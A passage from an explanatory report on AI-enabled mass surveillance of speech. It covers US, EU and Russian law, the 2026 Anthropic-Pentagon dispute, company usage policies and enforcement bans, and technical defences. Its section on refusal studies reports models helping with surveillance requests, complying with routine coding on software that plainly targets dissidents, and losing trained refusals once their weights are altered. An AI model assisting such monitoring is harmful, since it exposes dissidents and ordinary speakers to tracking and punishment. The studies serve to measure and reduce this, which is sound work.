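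Most courts read the Wiretap Act as covering only the capture of a conversation as it happens, so running new software on an old recording is not an interception. Courts also usually let the police re-examine evidence they lawfully hold without a new warrant. A police force could probably transcribe its whole body-camera archive and search it for people who had criticised the mayor, unless a state law or its own policy forbade this. Punishing the critics for what they said would violate the First Amendment, but they would need to find out about the search before they could challenge the punishment on that basis.

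The usual defence of this approach is that a detective should not need a judge's permission to reread a file. This is reasonable for one file, but much less so for a million recordings. Legislators had little reason to restrict searches on that scale when such searches were impractical.

One court has treated searching an archive as an intrusion separate from collecting it. The government had collected messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, without a warrant while monitoring foreigners. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching the collected material for his communications without a warrant, even though the collection was lawful. She still refused to exclude the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. Other trial courts don't have to follow the decision, but its reasoning could apply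 to any large archive of speech.

### Section 702

The government had collected Hasbajrami's messages under an earlier version of the power now known as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Ordinarily, FISA requires the government to show a special court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court instead reviewed the government's general procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the collected communications. The court could approve these procedures for up to a year, and the government could then order American communications companies to help.

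According to Michigan Public (2026), agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year under this power, and the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Agencies may not target Americans, but if Nadia phones a targeted cousin abroad, they can collect her side of the call too. Members of Congress mostly disagree about whether the FBI and other agencies should need a warrant to search the archive for Americans like Nadia.

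Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection did not stop. The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they run out. Companies might doubt they still have to cooperate, but in 2008 the court held that similar orders survived the end of an earlier law. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

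If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target after that date. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order that could fill the gap. An executive order, rather than FISA, already governs most surveillance that agencies carry out abroad, and the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners overseas. An American agency that ran a programme like Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls would therefore face fewer obstacles under American law if it targeted foreigners abroad rather than Americans.

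### Buying instead of collecting

American agencies can also buy information that they would need a warrant to demand. They argue that *Carpenter* applies when the government forces a company to hand over records, not when a broker sells them. According to Just Security, US Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that sometimes includes what people wrote.

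In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a 2022 intelligence report that acknowledged that purchased data "can be misused to pry into private lives". A 2024 policy calls for extra protection for sensitive data but lets each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" amount of information about Americans and which safeguards to apply.

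No comparable purchases of recorded conversations have come to light. Another federal law generally prevents phone companies and online storage services from selling the contents of their customers' communications. But it has exceptions for consent, and it may not cover an app that records its own users and sells the transcripts. Such an app would still have to obey state consent laws. If it did, an agency that bought the transcripts could make much the same argument that agencies now make about location data.

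### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a public dispute over purchased data. News organisations reported that it concerned bulk commercial data rather than ambient audio.

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. In January 2026 it asked for unrestricted use "for all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was buying records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of anyone's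 life.

The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarises reports in the New York Times and the Atlantic, based on anonymous sources, about the last hours of the talks. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wanted permission to process commercial data such as location records and browsing histories. The Atlantic's report also listed chatbot queries, search histories and card payments. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but wanted a binding promise that commercial data on Americans would be off limits, which the Pentagon refused to give.

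The FISA material in Anthropic's offer comes from electronic eavesdropping and can include phone calls, some of them with Americans. The company was therefore willing to support a use much closer to mass listening than the one it rejected, as long as the target was foreign and the collection was lawful.

The Pentagon maintained that no exception was needed. A spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Just Security points out that this depends on the definition of mass surveillance, because the Pentagon does not count purchases of commercial data, or foreign-intelligence programmes that pick up Americans' messages, as mass domestic surveillance. If so, the spokesman could have been telling the truth, and a contract for any lawful use would still allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

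Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who thought the dispute was more about personalities and politics than policy. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to letting either the Pentagon or a company set the rules. Feldstein's objection is stronger because, whatever the two sides thought of each other, they disagreed about a practice on which Congress has set few rules.

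Talks collapsed on 27 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. According to an appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the formal decision on 3 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

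OpenAI reached its own agreement that same night. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out terms that allow "all lawful purposes" but forbid "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the parties added a term that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

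As written, the added terms cover the data over which Anthropic's talks had failed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken these terms. For example, an analyst who searches a large purchased dataset for foreigners could also process information about many Americans without deliberately monitoring any of them. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI.

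Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and barred the administration from enforcing measures against it, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The judge found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", as quoted in EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). She did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

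On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the other designation, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

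On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases. But the litigation is about how the government treated a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make it illegal to buy Americans' data and analyse it with another company's model.

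### Europe

European law puts more limits on what happens to a recording once it is made. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to process it. The company must also state its purpose and may not later use the recording for an incompatible one. A bank that records calls to settle disputes can't simply search them for customers' political opinions. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

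A separate EU directive covers police, with similar principles but more room for exceptions. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it may not apply to someone who records dinner with friends, though it does apply to a company that processes the recording. National law can be stricter. In Germany, secretly recording someone's private speech is a crime that carries up to three years in prison.

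Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or the sound of a voice. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't apply to tracking customers' anger. Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, so suppliers must meet requirements such as testing and documentation.

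The guidelines also place sentiment analysis of written text outside the ban, because text is not biometric data. An employer might therefore try to avoid the ban by transcribing calls and analysing only the words, which is usually more reliable than analysing the voice. Even if the ban did not apply, data-protection and employment law still would.

Intelligence agencies are exempt from most of these rules. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company runs them, and the GDPR does not cover national-security work either. However, the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government orders phone companies to keep or hand over customers' data for national security.

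When an agency taps a cable itself, the main limit is the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the EU such as Britain. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that countries may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards from start to finish. A body independent of the government must authorise the interception before it starts, and the law must set rules for searching, sharing, storing and deleting the material. Countries must also provide independent supervision and a way to challenge the surveillance afterwards.

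Britain's system at the time failed because a minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. The warrant applications also did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for terms linked to a particular person.

The Court regarded bulk interception as a series of stages that become more intrusive as an agency moves from collecting communications to having analysts examine them. Language models fit this sequence poorly, because a model that summarises every call on arrival examines the contents before anyone has chosen a search term. The Court required safeguards at every stage, although an agency could argue that the serious intrusion begins only when an analyst reads a summary. Approving a few categories of search terms would provide little protection if analysts could then query the archive however they liked.

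### Russia

A formal requirement for a court order can achieve little in practice. In Russia, the security services need an order to listen to a call, but they don't have to show it to the phone company, which must install equipment that gives them direct access to its network. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this arrangement violated the right to privacy because it was especially open to abuse. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

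Another law requires Russian phone companies to store, at their own expense, the contents of calls and text messages for up to six months and records of who contacted whom for three years. This doesn't prove that the security services transcribe the calls, but it creates an archive they could use the software on. In the United States or the EU, a government that wanted such an archive of domestic calls would have to change the law and then defend the new law in court.

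### Bills in Congress

The most urgent American proposals concern Section 702. One House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend it unchanged. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search the collected material for Americans and would narrow the range of companies that must help the government. Of the two, only the Senate bill would restrict the analysis of communications that an agency has already collected lawfully.

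The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the power before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta thinks the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major changes, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

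Other bills would restrict the government's purchases of data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar bills are pending, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which has sponsors in both parties. A ban on such purchases would put into law much of what Anthropic tried to get by contract, and it would apply no matter which company's model an agency used.

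Neither a warrant rule for Section 702 nor a ban on purchases would stop a city's police from transcribing and searching their own body-camera recordings. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

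## Can AI companies or technical defences prevent it?

Where the law permits mass monitoring, the companies that supply the software can still refuse to take part. People can also protect some of their own conversations, though mostly calls rather than face-to-face ones.

### What the companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications or associations. Because the ban includes tracking "through analysis of previously collected data", it would cover a police force that searched its old body-camera recordings for the mayor's critics, a search that American law mostly allows. Customers also may not use Claude to build surveillance tools of this kind, to pick out content for a government to censor or, except for medical or safety reasons, to infer people's emotions.

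OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" without permission. Using OpenAI's services for law enforcement, intelligence or national security requires the company's approval. Its ban on inferring emotions covers only work and education, like the EU's, and is narrower than Anthropic's.

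Both companies' policies could allow some government monitoring. Anthropic may agree different limits with a government customer if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's principles for national-security work rule out mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people within a government's own jurisdiction. If a parliament authorised a national archive of phone calls and set some limits on its use, the archive might fall outside that definition. OpenAI would still object if officials used the archive to punish people for lawful speech. The ban on domestic surveillance would not cover an agency that recorded a foreign population. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved limits like these, and The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without having the same problem.

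Companies can also change their rules. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms.

To enforce its policy, Anthropic monitors how people use its models. It can block an answer, warn a customer, or suspend or close an account. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and users can appeal. But a company can catch misuse only by examining what its customers type, which is itself a kind of bulk monitoring. Giving customers more privacy therefore limits how much the company can see of what they do with the model.

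### Banned accounts

In the best-known enforcement case, OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes how the users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a program meant to search posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims.

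One account used ChatGPT to fix code that seemed to belong to the program. For the analysis, the code mostly specified Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, run through Ollama, which lets people run models on their own computers. The ban therefore ended the users' access to ChatGPT for programming and copywriting, but did not take away the model that would analyse the posts. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the program.

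OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes similar later cases. One user wanted plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. A third user asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, but it returned only public information, which did not include their names.

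OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the case closest to monitoring speech. The users wanted a system that would collect posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis in bulk and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data, but did not suggest how to collect it. Withholding advice on collection would do little to hinder a government that already controlled the phone network, since it would have the recordings and might need help only with organising them.

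OpenAI usually can't tell what happens outside its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one exception, in which the company found online activity against dissidents and critics around the world that matched some of the tactics a banned user had described. All these cases come from OpenAI's own reports, so they include only misuse that the company detected and chose to publish.

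### Do the models refuse?

Companies can ban people only after they have used the model, but a refusal could stop the work before it starts. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, published in October 2026, Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University entered 55 plainly worded surveillance requests on ChatGPT's public website. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60 percent. It helped with six of the seven requests about physical surveillance, including one for a hidden network of microphones in apartments, but with only two of the seven requests for systems that would act with little human review.

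These figures don't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to bring out a wide range of responses, tried each one once without a prefix, and tested only ChatGPT, whose website did not show which version was answering. One person judged the answers, and the yes-or-no scoring did not distinguish a rough outline from a usable design. The researchers also did not check how much of the information a web search would have found. They suspect that much of it is available but scattered, and that ChatGPT mainly gathers it and adapts it to the user's situation. If so, ChatGPT would help a small police force or a stalker more than an experienced surveillance engineer.

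In *SocialHarmBench*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) found much less compliance. They gave eight models 585 requests about political and social harms, including 98 about surveillance, and used a program to judge whether each answer complied.

| Model | How people get it | Surveillance requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Through the maker's service | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Through the maker's service | 10% |
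| GPT-4o | Through the maker's service | 16% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | By download | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | By download | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | By download | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | By download | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | By download | 36% |

A second scoring program ranked the models in almost exactly the same order, though with smaller differences between them. All eight models are now old, and the downloadable ones are small, so the table can't show how today's best downloadable models behave. But Llama 3.1 8B is the model named in the Chinese monitoring program's code.

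The two studies differ partly because Pandey and colleagues left out requests that could have an innocent purpose, while Hussain and Vincent kept them. For example, an airport could ask for help connecting 500 cameras to face-recognition software, whereas the purpose of a request to design a system for tracking dissidents is clear.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall measured how much the wording of a request affects whether AI models comply. In March 2026 he tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments, including mass surveillance. When he asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

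Hall then asked the five models to do routine programming work on software whose code made its authoritarian purpose fairly obvious, and all of them did almost everything he asked. GPT-5.4, for example, improved a system for flagging posts that criticised government officials. In a rare refusal, Opus 4.6 would not improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities. Other language models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgements. But scoring errors could not easily explain such a large gap between the models' responses to direct requests and to programming work.

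Companies can train models to do better on such tests. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate its models, and Opus 4.8 improved on earlier results. Anthropic also has its own tests for tracking and surveillance. A good score means less once a model has trained on the same scenarios, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

### Ordinary office work

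A model that refused every openly repressive request could still do most of the tasks involved in mass listening, because the agency doesn't have to explain its purpose and each task looks like an ordinary office request. The requests below could apply to a business meeting or to the call between Nadia and Tom, the friends planning to meet at the fountain.

| Request | In an office | In a monitoring system |
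|---|---|---|
| Transcribe and translate this call | A record for a colleague abroad | A record for an analyst who doesn't know the language |
| List who agreed to do what | Tasks after a meeting | Who is going on Saturday, and what they will bring |
| Sort these calls by subject | Common customer complaints | Calls that may be about a protest |
| Note who passes on instructions | Who manages a project | Whether Jo leads the group |

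A model that refused these requests would be useless to most of its paying customers. Speech recognisers have even less basis for refusing, because they generally turn sound into text without any instruction that explains the purpose.

The company can look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating texts or fixing code, which may be harmless or part of an abusive operation. OpenAI therefore looks at how a user behaves over time. This approach exposed the Chinese accounts, whose users described their plans quite openly, but it would work less well against an agency that sent only transcripts and bland instructions through a contractor's account. An agency can also divide the work between suppliers so that none of them sees the whole system. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses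 of AI* (2026) notes that the people the company bans may use different models for different parts of an operation.

Hall presents the case against expecting more from the models. A government request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be legitimate administration or part of a system of repression, and the model often can't distinguish the two. On this view, elected governments and courts, not private companies, should decide what officials may do. This is a good reason not to make a model the only safeguard, but a weaker reason for a model to ignore code whose stated purpose is to target dissidents, especially when the maker's own policy forbids such work.

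### Models without a supervisor

When an agency downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the maker can't see the requests or cut off access. A licence may forbid surveillance, but the maker would have to learn about the violation from someone else and then take the agency to court.

Which safeguards remain in a copy of a model depends on where the maker put them. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish checks in a company's online service, which apply only there, from refusals trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Every copy of the model includes those refusals, but anyone who has the weights can change them. When Pandey and colleagues altered the weights of five downloadable models, nearly all gave harmful answers to more than 90 percent of the requests.

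Trained refusals can also serve a government's interests. Liu and colleagues gave ten models identical political requests set in different countries. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The study did not test surveillance requests, but it shows that a refusal can obstruct people organising a protest as well as people watching them.

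Supporters of company controls can reply that software alone isn't enough for mass monitoring. Fairly few companies have the strongest models, the largest data centres and the engineers who know how to run them. Unit 8200, for example, needed Microsoft's storage, and Microsoft eventually cut off some of its services.

How much this control matters depends on the kind of speech. The example city of one million people needs about 300 processors to transcribe clear speech, and the transcripts come to 24 billion tokens a day, or

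24,000,000,000 / 86,400 = about 278,000 tokens a second.

If one processor running a small downloadable model can read 5,000 tokens a second, a fairly cautious assumption, the city needs another 56 processors. A government ministry could buy 350 or 400 processors and keep them in one building, where no cloud company could switch them off. Separating the voices in conversations recorded across a room would take far more, roughly 88,000 to 205,000 processors with the research systems described earlier, and few organisations have that many. A chip maker or cloud company could therefore still prevent the most thorough kind of ambient monitoring, at least until the software becomes more efficient.

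Denying an agency the best models would also make its system less accurate. That protects people if the agency gives up, or if it needs accurate results to find anyone. If it keeps going and tolerates false alarms, a weaker model may flag more innocent people. The small Llama model in Haman's test, for instance, missed nearly all the sarcasm.

Contracts and company policies also depend on the people who run the company. Hall argues that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards, so the rules that restrain such people have to come from outside the model.

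### What technical protections cover

People who don't want to rely on companies or governments can make their speech harder to collect or use. Each method protects against only part of the monitoring process.

| Protection | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | The sound of a call between two devices | Often who called whom and when, and the sound in each room |
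| Processing on the device | Sound that would otherwise go to a company | Whatever the device stores or sends on |
| Short retention | Old conversations | Anything someone copies before deletion |
| Microphone switch | Talk near that device | Talk near anyone else's device |
| Sound masking | Words within range of the masking sound | Words that better microphones or software can recover |
| Voice anonymisation | The identity of the voice | The words |

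End-to-end encryption is the most effective defence against the bulk collection of calls. It forces an agency to break into individual phones, which brings back much of the cost that AI removes. But it can't protect Nadia and Tom when they talk in Tom's kitchen, where a visitor's wristband can record them both. And if someone invites a meeting assistant to an encrypted call, it receives the audio like any other participant.

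Processing speech on the device keeps recordings off a company's servers, and deleting them quickly limits what anyone can seize from the device or the company. At two million hours a day, the example city's archive would hold 730 million hours after a year. If the operator deleted each recording after a week, the archive would hold only 14 million hours, or 98 percent less. Deletion would not stop an agency that copied the archive every week.

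A court can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September. Processing speech on the user's device gives stronger protection than a promise to delete it from a server, because the company never receives the speech and so can't hand it over.

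A switch that cuts power to the microphone is reliable, but an on-screen mute button may not be. In 2022, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Loyola University Chicago found that the popular video-meeting apps they examined could still access the microphone when the user had muted it. One app regularly sent measurements of the sound level to its maker. The researchers could usually tell from those measurements alone which of six activities, such as cooking or typing, was going on in the room, but they did not recover any speech.

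Sound masking adds noise that makes speech harder to record or transcribe. Researchers at the University of Chicago built a bracelet in 2020 that emits ultrasound, which people can't hear but many microphones register as noise. In 2022 a team at Columbia University tested software that predicts what a speaker is about to say and plays quiet sounds designed to confuse a speech recogniser. The software raised the share of words that one recogniser got wrong from roughly a tenth to about four-fifths. After the researchers retrained the recogniser on disguised speech, it still got about half the words wrong.

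The Columbia result is impressive, but a transcript with half its words wrong can still reveal the subject of a long conversation. An agency could keep the recording and try again with newer software, when it is too late for the speakers to mask what they said. Masking also has to work against every microphone in range, including those the speakers don't know about.

Voice anonymisation changes how a voice sounds while keeping the words clear. Someone could use it before sending a recording to a transcription service, for example, so that the service could not add the voice to a database. It does not help against a hidden microphone, which picks up the original voice.

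Researchers test voice anonymisation by measuring how well speaker-recognition software can match the altered voices to known people. They usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software is set so that it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. A rate near zero means the anonymisation has failed, and 50 percent means the software does no better than chance. In the First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge, a 2025 competition, teams tried to defeat some of the better anonymisation systems. The best attacks cut the equal error rate by 25 to 44 percent compared with a standard attack, which would lower a rate of 40 percent to between 22 and 30 percent. The software would still make many mistakes, but it would do much better than chance, and an agency with several recordings of the same person could combine the results.

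Even a perfect voice disguise would leave the words in the transcript unchanged. If Nadia anonymised her voice but mentioned Tom, Jo and the sheet they had painted, an analyst who knew any of them could probably work out who was speaking.
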